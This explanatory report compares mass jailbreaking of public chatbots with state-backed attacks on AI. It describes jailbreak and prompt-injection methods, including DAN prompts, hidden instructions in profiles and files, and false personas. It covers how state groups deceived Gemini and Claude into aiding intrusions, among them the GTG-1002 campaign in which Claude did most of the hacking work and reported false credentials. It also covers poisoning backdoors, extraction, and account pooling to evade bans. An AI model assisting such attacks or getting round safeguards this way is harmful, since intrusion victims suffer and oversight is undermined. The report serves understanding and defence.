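# Mass jailbreaking of public chatbots compared with targeted attacks by states

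## What counts as mass jailbreaking, and what counts as an attack by a state?

A public chatbot is a large language model that almost anyone can use through a chat window. The model is a program that has learned to predict what comes next in a text by training on enormous amounts of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known chatbots. Their makers try to stop them from giving some kinds of help, such as instructions for weapons or working malicious software, and users try to get around those limits. *Mass jailbreaking* means all of those attempts taken together. There are a vast number of them, most are crude, and the people who make them mostly act alone, for reasons ranging from boredom to crime.

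Governments also attack AI systems. A *state-backed actor* is a hacking or influence group that works for a government or with its support. Such groups attack less often than the public does, but with more money, patience and skill. States do several different things to AI systems, and only one of them is much like mass jailbreaking, so it is hard to say whether states or the public are the greater threat.

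### How a chatbot's safeguards work

*Safeguards* are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help: refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring and account bans. Developers combine them because no single one is reliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review for policymakers chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this strategy defence-in-depth.

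In refusal training, the developer trains the model before release to decline requests for, say, malicious code. Once the model is in use, its conversations are also screened by classifiers, AI systems that sort text into acceptable and suspect. When a classifier flags something, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company can automatically add instructions that steer the model's answer or, in a few cases, stop the answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a newer design with two stages. A check on the model's internal activity, which takes very little computation, screens every conversation, and only the suspicious ones go on to a stronger classifier. The second stage evaluates the question and answer together, since an answer can look innocent without the question. The two stages add about 1% to the computation required.

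Filters block some harmless requests and miss some dangerous ones, and the developer has to choose which mistake to accept more of. For Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, Anthropic set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. Honest users get more refusals, but fewer dangerous requests get through.

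Monitoring and bans work more slowly. Anthropic summarises individual conversations, then looks across the summaries for accounts whose behaviour seems harmful only in aggregate, such as an automated propaganda campaign. It may then warn the user or ban the account. The survey *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences against jailbreaks into five kinds by where they act: on the input, in the model's standing instructions, in its training, during the writing of the answer, and on the finished output. The list does not include account bans, so an attacker in a test of those five defences can keep trying after attempts that might get a paying customer banned.

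### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A *jailbreak* is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Xu and colleagues give the idea a formal shape. Let P be a harmful request that the model M would normally refuse, and let T be the attacker's way of rewriting it. The attack succeeds if

Judge(M(T(P)), P) = true

A judge, often another model, checks the response to the rewritten request against the original request and decides whether the attacker got what they wanted. The judge needs the original because the rewriting may have disguised it beyond recognition. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. *Transfer* means that an attack built against one model also works on another.

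Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which only unlock requests inside the safety margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour. The worst kind is the *universal jailbreak*, which can be reused and works on most harmful requests in a domain. Someone who wants to do serious damage usually needs answers to many questions, and a universal jailbreak saves them from having to find a new jailbreak for each one.

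*Prompt injection*, a related term that dates from 2022, means an attacker's use of instructions that override the ones a model already has. In the direct kind, the attacker is the user. Suppose a bank instructs its chatbot to discuss only accounts and loans, and a customer persuades it to write a limerick. In the indirect kind, the attacker is someone else, who hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or a file. For example, Tom's Hardware reported that a LinkedIn user put a note in their profile telling any AI that scanned it to address them as "My Lord" and to write only in the English of about the year 900. The user then received recruitment spam in Old English.

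In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), an essay for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that prompt injection works because language models do not distinguish instructions from data. They only predict the next piece of text from the text before it. SQL injection, an older weakness in databases, looks similar but can be properly fixed, because a database can keep commands and data apart. David C suspects that prompt injection may never have such a fix, and advises designers to limit what a model can do after somebody has fooled it.

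People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained about this in a post titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. Two years later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) still described a jailbreak that relies on a false persona as "a simple form of prompt injection". The confusion is partly understandable, because a jailbreak can work by overriding a model's instructions. It is more useful to distinguish the two by who gets hurt. A jailbreak gives the user something the developer wanted to withhold, whereas the user is normally the victim of an indirect prompt injection.

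### Three things a state may do

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST, sorts attackers by what they control. An attacker may be able to send the model queries, alter outside material that the model reads, tamper with its training data, or change the model itself. Combining these categories with what governments want from AI gives three roles.

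**Misusing a public model as a customer.** A state-backed group opens accounts and asks for help with hacking or propaganda, as groups from several countries have done. It controls only its own queries. It faces the same refusals, filters and bans as other users, so it needs a jailbreak to get forbidden help. Its advantages are persistence, a supply of replacement accounts, and skilled staff who can make use of a partial answer.

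A state might attack a model or its maker, for example by stealing the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. With the weights, it can run a private copy that has no filters and no account to ban. Vassilev and colleagues also describe retraining a model to remove its refusals, which makes a jailbreak unnecessary.

*Model extraction*, also called distillation, is a slower way to get something similar by querying a model many times to train a copy of its abilities. Vassilev and colleagues use "model extraction" more narrowly, for recovering details of a model's architecture and parameters. Refusal training does little against distillation because the queries go through the same interface as ordinary use and can each be harmless. Limits on the number of queries help, though Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated, well-resourced attackers can get round them.

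An attacker can also poison a model by planting material in the data from which it learns. A small fraction of the data may be enough, and the planted material is very hard to find in a huge dataset. Poisoning can create a backdoor, a word or phrase that later acts as a universal jailbreak for anyone who knows it. Because the attacker prepares this jailbreak before the model exists, counting attempts against the finished chatbot doesn't reveal it.

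**Attacking an AI system that an opponent relies on.** The attacker tries to make someone else's system fail its user by leaking a document, giving a false summary or misreading a scene. The attacker may have no account and never send a query. This category includes indirect prompt injection and tampering with what a camera captures.

| What the state does | What it has to control | Who is harmed | Nearest thing the public does |
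|---|---|---|---|
| Misuses a public model as a customer | Its own accounts and queries | Third parties, such as hacking victims | Mass jailbreaking |
| Attacks a model or its maker | The maker's computers, some of the training data, or a very large number of queries | The maker, then anyone on the wrong end of the copy or the backdoor | Unauthorised copying by companies, in the case of extraction |
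| Attacks a system an opponent relies on | Material or scenes that the system takes in | The system's own user | Pranks and fraud by indirect injection |

Mass jailbreaking is comparable to a state's attack only when the state uses the chatbot as a customer. Amateurs and state professionals then face the same product and safeguards, and success means the same thing for both, so one can sensibly ask whether a thousand of the former or ten of the latter get further. Attack success rates on harmful questions measure how well a chatbot's refusals hold up, which is unrelated to whether a spy can copy its weights or how often thefts occur. Claims that chatbots face "more attacks" than military systems often compare typed requests from curious users with intrusions that took months to prepare.

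The roles are not completely separate. Vassilev and colleagues point out that indirect injections can use the same techniques as direct ones, including jailbreaks. A trick that a teenager finds in a public chatbot could therefore appear in a document meant for a foreign ministry's assistant, even though the two attackers have nothing else in common.

### Three kinds of military deployment

"Military AI" needs the same sorting, because it covers systems that an enemy would have to reach in completely different ways.

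Office assistants, such as those on the US military's GenAI.mil, are chatbots for drafting, searching and summarising. They are closely related to civilian chatbots, and large numbers of staff use them for routine work. Some staff will try to jailbreak them, for the same reasons people jailbreak public chatbots. Indirect injection is a more serious risk, because outsiders can plant instructions in the emails or web pages an assistant reads.

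Decision support on classified networks is a smaller and more closed use of AI. A model helps analysts and commanders digest intelligence or compare plans, on networks cut off from the public internet. A foreign attacker can't simply type into it, and would have to use an insider, a model or software component poisoned before installation, or the intelligence itself, some of which comes from sources the enemy may control.

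Most AI in weapons and sensors isn't a chatbot. A system that picks out vehicles in drone footage classifies images, so it has no conversation or refusals for an attacker to get around. The attacker would instead alter the scene in front of the camera. Vassilev and colleagues cite civilian examples of what can go wrong. Some altered images led vision systems to read stop signs as speed limit signs, and others made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes. Jailbreak statistics are almost irrelevant to such systems.

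The same model may be governed by different rules in civilian and military products. Anthropic's public *Usage Policy* forbids customers to use its models for targeting, fire control or battlefield management, but the company reserves the right to sign contracts with certain governments that adjust such restrictions to their missions. An answer that counts as a safeguard failure in the civilian product could therefore be permitted in a military one, so a success rate measured on the first can't simply be applied to the second.

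### Two meanings of failure

We can define failure by how often attacks get past safeguards, which the attack success rate measures, or by how bad the worst case is. The same system can do well under one definition and badly under the other.

Anthropic found that its first generation of filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But outsiders it paid to try to break those filters found one universal jailbreak, which is enough for an attacker who has it. For the next generation, the company reports one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours of testing. These are a developer's tests of its own product, but the company deserves credit for reporting the rate and the worst finding separately, because neither can be worked out from the other.

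*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers a public competition to hijack AI agents, models that act on a user's behalf, through indirect injection. Over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, but some failed much more often than others.

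Severity is harder to measure than frequency, and disagreements about it have consequences. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards so that it identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating an attack. The US government responded with export controls. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic said the jailbreak was minor because every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. There was no agreed scale for rating the jailbreak's severity.

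Anthropic then published a draft scale for grading the severity of jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The grade depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. Each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below it. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have scored high. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw. Severity therefore depends on circumstances outside the model as well as on the model itself, and a success rate doesn't capture this.

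The difference between the two meanings matters most for states. Vassilev and colleagues caution that current tests may underestimate the weaknesses open to attackers with more time, resources or luck. A low success rate among volunteers who had a few weeks is good evidence about what the public can do, but weaker evidence about what an agency can do with a year to spend on one target.

That leaves two questions. The first is whether the number of attempts or the skill behind them better predicts failure, and the answer may differ for frequent and grave failures. The second is whether civilian or military deployments face more *adversarial pressure*, meaning the total effort that opponents spend on making a system fail, counting the number of attempts, skill, access and persistence. A million casual attempts to jailbreak a chatbot and one patient operation against a training set both add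 to that total, but there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other.

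## How much adversarial prompting do public chatbots receive, and how skilled is it?

Chatbot companies could answer both parts of this question from their records, but they publish very little of that data. Outsiders have to rely on surveys, public collections of conversations, and the forums where people share jailbreaks.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) draws on 2,224,629 conversations from six public datasets. Almost 90% came from two general collections, LMSYS and WildChat, which hold about a million conversations each. The others were OASST2, a smaller general collection; ShareGPT, a defunct site that encouraged people to post their wildest ChatGPT conversations; and two sets from DEF CON hacker conference events where participants attack models to expose their weaknesses.

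Software scored the conversations for toxicity. A conversation counted as a failed jailbreak if only the user's side scored above 0.5, and as a successful one if both sides did. This gave 73,941 failures and 36,288 successes, together about 5% of the conversations.

The researchers then asked whether jailbreaks are more complex than ordinary talk. From a sample of 103,981 conversations they computed twelve measures of the user's text, including its length, the variety of its vocabulary, its reading difficulty, how far a computer can compress it, and how well a small language model can predict it. To compare two groups they used a statistic called Cliff's delta. Pick one jailbreak and one ordinary conversation at random, and let X and Y be their scores on some measure. Then

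δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y)

A delta of 1 means that the jailbreak always scores higher, and 0 means that neither group tends to. The mean across 36 comparisons was 0.016, which means that, ignoring ties, the jailbreak scores higher 50.8% of the time. Only three comparisons exceeded 0.15 in either direction, the level below which the researchers call a difference negligible, so the low mean isn't the result of large positive and negative effects cancelling out. Successful jailbreaks were somewhat longer than normal conversations (0.20), with less varied vocabulary (−0.18) and lower scores on the compression measure (−0.16). These three differences may be one effect, since longer texts repeat more words anyway.

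The complexity of users' messages also barely changed over time (mean delta −0.025) in WildChat, the only dataset with dates spread over a long enough period to check. The chatbots' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, which Creo and colleagues credit to updates of the underlying models. They found no power law, a pattern in which extremely complex attempts are rare but keep turning up as the data grow. They conclude that ordinary people are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity, and that developers can therefore catch up with them. Their main worry is that academic researchers will publish cleverer jailbreaks, which the public can then copy.

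### What the toxicity score counts

This result is a poor count of attackers because its definition of a jailbreak ignores intent. Creo and colleagues openly chose to count harmful or toxic output whatever the user wanted, because intent is hard to read from a log. That is a defensible way to study such text. But by this method, a user who swears at a chatbot over a ruined recipe and gets a civil answer has attempted a jailbreak and failed, while one who writes a foul-mouthed gangster story with the chatbot's help may have succeeded.

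Polite requests cause the opposite error. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, put 55 plain requests for help with surveillance to ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026. One asked for the technical specifications of a covert audio network in an apartment building. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance on 33 of the 55 with no trick at all. Requests like that can be dangerous without containing a rude word, and a toxicity score would file most of them under normal conversation. (Another 55 requests, written as jailbreaks, got substantive guidance 40 times. They covered different scenarios, so the gap between 33 and 40 doesn't measure what the tricks added.)

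The label also affects how to interpret the finding about skill. A competent attacker who expects a filter will try to look harmless. If this works, the text scores low for toxicity and lands in the normal group, while clumsy and abusive attempts stay in the jailbreak group. That sorting would shrink any difference in complexity between the groups, even if skilled attackers did write in a distinctive way, so it may produce part of the null result. To estimate how large a part, people would have to read a sample of the conversations and judge what each user was trying to do.

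Wording is a weak guide to an attacker's skill because most of the work in a good jailbreak happens before the final text exists. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic paid outsiders to attack an older version of its classifiers, the four attacks that got answers to every test question took an average of 27 hours each to find. Measures of vocabulary or reading difficulty don't capture that time, and they can't distinguish the person who found the attack from someone who later copied it.

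The trend over time also comes from old data, collected when simple tricks often worked and users had little reason to try harder. Some of those tricks now work less well. In a pilot for the 2026 test, Hussain found that ChatGPT frequently refused well-known phrases from the early jailbreaks. Logs from 2023 can't show whether users have responded to better safeguards by becoming more skilled or by giving up.

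The evidence supports only a modest claim, that the great majority of people who are openly abusive or provocative towards a chatbot write much as everyone else does. More recent evidence supports it too. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes a red-teaming challenge in which 51% of the hostile dialogues relied on impersonation or a fictional scene, which are among the oldest tricks. But we can infer little from this about the most skilled attackers, who would be few and hard to recognise by their prose.

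### How many attempts a day?

Any estimate of adversarial prompting has to start from total traffic. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers the use of OpenAI's consumer chatbot from its launch until July 2025. According to figures National Review quotes from the paper, 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week by the end of that period, which is about 2.6 billion a day, or about 26 a week for each user.

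A current total is harder to find. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026, but it breaks messages down by topic, country and type of user without giving their number. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was about to reach a billion weekly users in mid-2026. If a billion people each send 26 messages a week, ChatGPT receives about 3.7 billion a day. The true number could well be higher, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first.

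There are three ways to get from there to a number of jailbreak attempts, and none of them is good.

One way to measure adversarial prompting is to survey users. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened a representative sample of 3,270 British adults in the summer of 2024 and analysed answers from 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. Many people jailbreak without knowing the word, so they first asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a request, and then whether the person had tried to get around the refusal. About a quarter had tried. This definition is broad enough to include anyone who rephrased a question after a refusal, but it fits the meaning of a jailbreak attempt better than a toxicity score does. It doesn't measure frequency, so someone who tried once counts the same as someone who tries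 every evening.

The second way to estimate the volume is to count the exchanges that developers' classifiers flag. Cunningham and colleagues ran Anthropic's newer classifiers in the background on real Claude traffic and found that they flagged 0.05% of it, or one exchange in 2,000. An earlier version had flagged 0.38%. These classifiers look only for requests connected with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they miss nearly everything that most jailbreakers want. They also raise false alarms. The newer system flagged far less than the earlier one even though it proved harder to break in testing, so unless requests about weapons fell sharply, most of what the earlier version flagged must have been innocent. The rate also depends on the threshold. The team set several of its classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, and a stricter setting would have flagged more of the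 same conversations.

The third way is to use the 5% figure from Creo and colleagues, though the estimate would have all the faults of the label. The figure refers to whole conversations, so using it also requires guessing how many messages a conversation contains.

| Basis | Assumptions | Attempts a day on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, low | A billion weekly users; a quarter of them jailbreak; each tries once a year | 0.7 million |
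| Survey, middle | The same, but each tries once a month | 8 million |
| Survey, high | The same, but each tries once a week | 36 million |
| Flags | 3.7 billion messages; 0.05% flagged, as on Claude; every flag is a real attempt; only weapons requests count | 1.8 million |
| Toxicity | 3.7 billion messages; five to ten in a conversation; 5% of conversations are attempts | 18 to 37 million |

A fair range is therefore about one million to forty million attempts a day on ChatGPT alone. A central estimate of five to ten million seems reasonable, or roughly one message in 500. The weakest assumption is how often each person tries, which no public data establishes. The survey share is also uncertain because it comes from one country in 2024, while ChatGPT's users now live all over the world.

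The range leaves out chatbots other than ChatGPT, such as Gemini and Claude, and attempts through programming interfaces, where a few people with a script can send as many prompts as a crowd. The testers who attacked Anthropic's older classifier sent 695,000 queries in total. OpenAI could replace this guesswork by publishing both how many requests its safeguards refuse or block each day and how many of those prove harmless when a person checks.

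### Why people do it

Most of those millions of attempts are probably not what a security officer would call attacks. Grosse and Ebert give curiosity, fun and the wish for information as the reasons people jailbreak chatbots, and they question whether jailbreaking should be treated only as a security problem.

The wish for information is an easily underrated motive for jailbreaking. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists thirteen subjects that OpenAI's rules restricted at the time, including malware and fraud but also legal opinions, financial advice and health consultation. Someone who argued with ChatGPT until it discussed their joint pain was therefore technically jailbreaking it.

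Sexual content is another reason people jailbreak chatbots, but the evidence is mostly indirect, and people may be shy of admitting it in a survey. One family of jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected focused ChatGPT so narrowly on sexual content that it refused to write campaign emails, saying its only purpose was to satisfy men's desires.

Status matters to a smaller group. Jailbreakers can easily earn strangers' respect by posting screenshots that show they got past a large company's safeguards, and they have an audience. A Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking gained 12,800 members in its first six months, and a website called JailbreakChat let visitors vote on which prompts worked best.

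Criminals also jailbreak chatbots, and jailbreak prompts have turned up in underground services built on public models. Nobody has a good count of these users, because they have good reason to lie in surveys and their requests may look like ordinary programming. Even if they made only one in a thousand jailbreak attempts, that would be several thousand a day on the middle estimate.

### A few discoverers, many copiers

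Shen and colleagues provide the best picture of how jailbreaks spread, although it is now dated. They gathered 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. They then grouped prompts with largely matching wording into 131 "communities", which are sets of similar texts, not groups of people.

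About nine in ten families of related jailbreak prompts contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, each of these small families was shared by two accounts on two sites over 42 days, while the large families averaged 24 accounts, seven sites and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suspect that the large families spread further because people repost prompts that work and write variants of them, but forget those that don't.

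The best known family of jailbreak prompts was DAN, short for "do anything now", which told ChatGPT to play a character who was free of its rules. It first appeared in the data on 8 January 2023, on a Reddit forum for prompt tips. A month later, variants were showing up in other forums and on Discord. Prompts usually reached websites last, on average 23 days after Reddit or Discord. But from September 2023, websites supplied about three quarters of new jailbreaks, some of them already packaged with a model so that users didn't have to copy a prompt. New versions of DAN stopped spreading after October.

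Most of the people sharing the prompts were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. Another 28, about 3%, shared jailbreaks over more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most active, on Discord, refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models. The people who share jailbreaks are a tiny part of the public that uses them.

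The work divides this way because finding a jailbreak takes patience, some feeling for how models respond, and a tolerance for repeated refusals, while copying one takes a few seconds and no understanding of why it works. Jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), half as long again as other prompts, but Shen and colleagues found no significant link between a prompt's length and its success. Copiers who pad out an old prompt may therefore not be making it any more effective.

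Developers can also read the jailbreaks that people copy from Reddit. In tests on the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, the large families of prompts had average attack success rates of 69% and 67% respectively. On the November version, the rate was 10%. That version refused even to add one and one when the question was attached to an old jailbreak, so OpenAI had apparently trained the model, or a filter in front of it, to recognise the texts themselves. The fix was narrow, since light rewording raised the success rate of the best remaining prompt from 48% to as much as 86%, and three prompts from the smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time unchanged.

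Some people who discovered jailbreaks kept them quiet. One family of prompts, which Shen and colleagues call "Anarchy", took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, and Discord members asked each other in comments not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. A collection of public jailbreaks will therefore tend to miss the ones whose owners most want to keep them working, and may make the typical jailbreaker look more careless than the best ones are.

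If there are five or ten million attempts a day, many of them must be copies of the same few texts, pasted in by unconnected people, and the model's developer may already have seen those texts. The 1,405 jailbreaks from 2023 fell into 131 families, only eleven of which had nine or more members.

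## What have states been seen doing to AI models and AI systems?

Most of the public evidence about state-backed groups and AI comes from the companies whose models they used, chiefly Google and Anthropic. These companies publish a good deal about how states use their models, less about attempts to copy or steal models, and very little about attacks on AI systems that a state's opponents rely on.

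### Ordinary requests and simple lies

Attackers use language models mostly as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting, as Google Threat Intelligence Group observed in May 2026. The table below gives a selection of groups from its reports of February, May and September 2026. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* and Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, summarise the September report. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's name for patient, capable groups. UNC marks a cluster of activity that analysts have not yet classified.)

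| Group | Linked to | What it wanted from AI models |
|---|---|---|
| APT42 | Iran | Email addresses of targets, believable stories for approaching them, translation, debugging of malware |
| UNC2970 | North Korea | Job roles and salaries at defence and security companies, to help it pose as a recruiter |
| APT45 | North Korea | Analysis of known software flaws and checks on code that exploits them |
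| APT41 | China | Explanations of open-source tools, translation of code |
| APT31 | China | Analysis of vulnerabilities and testing plans for particular US targets |
| APT24 | China | Propaganda, and ways to anonymise leaked data before passing it to journalists |
| UNC5792 | Russia | Help with bots that watch Telegram channels |

Many of these requests need no jailbreak, since a recruiter might also ask about salaries at defence companies. When a model did refuse, the groups tended to lie about who they were. In a case Google Threat Intelligence Group described in November 2025, a group linked to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the group had already broken into, and Gemini declined. The group asked again, claiming to be a contestant in a capture-the-flag exercise (a game in which security people practise hacking), and got useful help. It reused the story in later requests.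 An Iranian group posed as a student working on a final project. Google Threat Intelligence Group found APT31 posing as a security researcher testing a new tool, and UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor.

Google's first analysis of the subject, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), found that state groups had tried publicly available jailbreaks without success. By the end of that year, the groups were making up their own pretexts for requests by pretending to be someone else, and some of these worked. The pretexts were only slightly more inventive than the earlier attempts, and amateurs use the same technique.

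A simple lie can be enough because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. Google Threat Intelligence Group pointed out that the capture-the-flag prompts would have been harmless coming from a real contestant. The model can't check whether the user is one, and a developer that refused all such requests would lose a lot of honest customers. A state group that wants help with hacking therefore has little reason to spend weeks on a clever jailbreak. It might still be able to produce one, for example to get past the stricter filters on biological weapons.

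The lies state groups told AI models didn't always work. UNC795, a Chinese group, used Gemini several days a week, and Gemini refused to help it create forbidden tools. Google doesn't publish how many requests its models refused or answered, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often state groups' attacks succeed.

States also use AI models in bulk. APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to work through known flaws and test exploits. There is little sign that the group was repeatedly trying to get past refusals, but the volume suggests that state attackers don't always rely on a single well-crafted prompt.

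Groups also prepare for account bans. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw UNC6201, another Chinese group, try a publicly available program that automatically registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. UNC5673, which has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used software that pools accounts with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. If a provider bans one account, such a group still has many others. Pooling also spreads the group's requests across accounts, so a provider looking at a single account sees only a fragment of what the group is doing.

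### GTG-1002: a spying campaign run through Claude

The best known case is an espionage campaign by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

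The operators built a program around Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software. After a person entered a target, the program divided the attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate instances of Claude, none of which could see the whole attack. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for real security firms and were doing defensive testing.

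People stepped in at a few points to approve the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the choice of what data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The company inferred this from the volume of requests and their pace of several a second, which is faster than any person could work.

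This figure describes how the group divided its labour, not how often it succeeded. The pretext worked well, since Claude carried out the jobs for long enough to launch the campaign, but the hacking was less successful. If a handful means three to six, the group got into between a tenth and a fifth of its targets. Part of the trouble was that Claude reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check what it told them.

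Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the activity went on for so long, then spent ten days mapping it and banning accounts. Refusal training had failed to stop the campaign, and monitoring caught it only after it had done some damage. Persistence is usually an advantage for a state, but here it also exposed the group, since someone who asks one harmful question and logs off leaves much less to notice.

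Anthropic names no victims and gives no technical indicators, such as internet addresses or file signatures, that other companies could use to check whether the same group had attacked them. It also doesn't explain why it attributes the campaign to China. Outside security researchers complained about the missing indicators when the report came out, and some doubted that the campaign was as automated as Anthropic made it sound. Anthropic does overstate its case in places. It calls this a cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", although people approved every serious escalation, and it stresses the group's sophistication, although the hacking tools were mostly standard open-source ones.

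The core of the story is still credible because Anthropic had the logs and would probably have left out the invented passwords if it only wanted to impress people with its model. The attribution to the Chinese state is weaker because it rests on Anthropic's word.

According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), Google had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets as of September 2026. One group with alleged links to China had tried to design an automated hacking framework with Gemini, but got no further than trying to build it. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a growing shift from basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent frameworks.

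### Later spies and propagandists

Anthropic gave more detail in its next report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes indicators for many of its cases. One case, GTG-20006, matches what others have reported about Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. Microsoft had already described one of its methods, an attack on guests using hotel Wi-Fi, in July 2026.

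GTG-20006 planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents tested its malware against security products and kept revising it until the products no longer recognised it. Defenders have traditionally slowed spies by learning to recognise their tools, which forces the spies to build new ones. If rebuilding takes almost no effort, that defence is much less useful. People still chose the targets, and Anthropic notes that several of the most serious compromises in its report came from operations where a person directed every step.

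States also used Claude for propaganda. A Russian speaker in the Central African Republic used it to run a daily stream of pro-Russian content through a local radio station, and to handle the station's employment contracts and a system for scoring its staff. Claude objected to the political criteria in the scoring, so the operator gave them neutral names and continued. Claude also refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led security forces to act against them. The operator then switched to anonymous sources. Three Iranian accounts, each tied to a state propaganda institution, used Claude to write manuals, plan campaigns and invent personas.

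Four more accounts produced material for Russian state media. One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, had Claude turn local news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles, and spread false claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of September 2025. Another user, who worked for a state-owned outlet, had Claude write captions and scripts for live broadcasts. Anthropic could match some of Claude's text to published material, which reached audiences of widely varying size. One Telegram post drew about 2,000 views, while other text went out on air.

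In these cases, success depended more on distribution than on the model. Most of the propaganda that Anthropic found had little or no real audience, and the propaganda that reached the most people was broadcast by state media. A jailbreak can help a state produce more or better text, but it doesn't give the state a way to broadcast it.

### Have states attacked the models themselves?

Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in February 2026 that it had observed no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the state hacking and influence groups it tracks. "Direct attack" must have a narrow meaning here, presumably something like stealing a model or tampering with it, because the same report describes APT31 lying to Gemini to get help with hacking. The finding is also limited to those groups and to what Google noticed, and a competent thief of model weights would try hard to avoid detection.

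In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group called frontier models "highly resilient to direct compromise" and said that attackers were targeting the software around them. This software includes the libraries that connect a model to other programs and the add-ons, called skills, that let a model do particular jobs. In March, for example, criminals known as TeamPCP planted password-stealing code in LiteLLM, a widely used gateway between companies' software and various AI models. An attacker who gets in this way can use a company's AI, or read what passes through it, without jailbreaking the model.

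The reports from the autumn of 2026 also describe thefts of AI models themselves, though by extortionists. SiliconANGLE describes one case in which the thieves took a healthcare company's drug research and its own AI model, and demanded money to keep them secret. Technology and media companies suffered similar thefts.

The clearest attempt to reach an unreleased frontier model also came from a criminal. A Russian speaker with a history of breaking into hotel booking systems, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020, hid instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system would process. The instructions caused the system to reveal the vendor's keys for several AI services. The attacker then used similar methods on about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. More than a dozen approaches failed, and Anthropic's own systems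 remained secure.

This supports Google's view that the surrounding software is the easier target. It is weak evidence about states, because they could have tried the same thing more quietly.

### Extraction campaigns by companies

Model extraction involves the largest numbers of prompts, and it is the easiest activity to blame on a state when a company is responsible. In February 2026, Google described a large campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. Google attributed such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) says Google called the culprits "commercially motivated". Mitchell reports that by September Google was regularly seeing coordinated campaigns, some of which exceeded 100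 million prompts.

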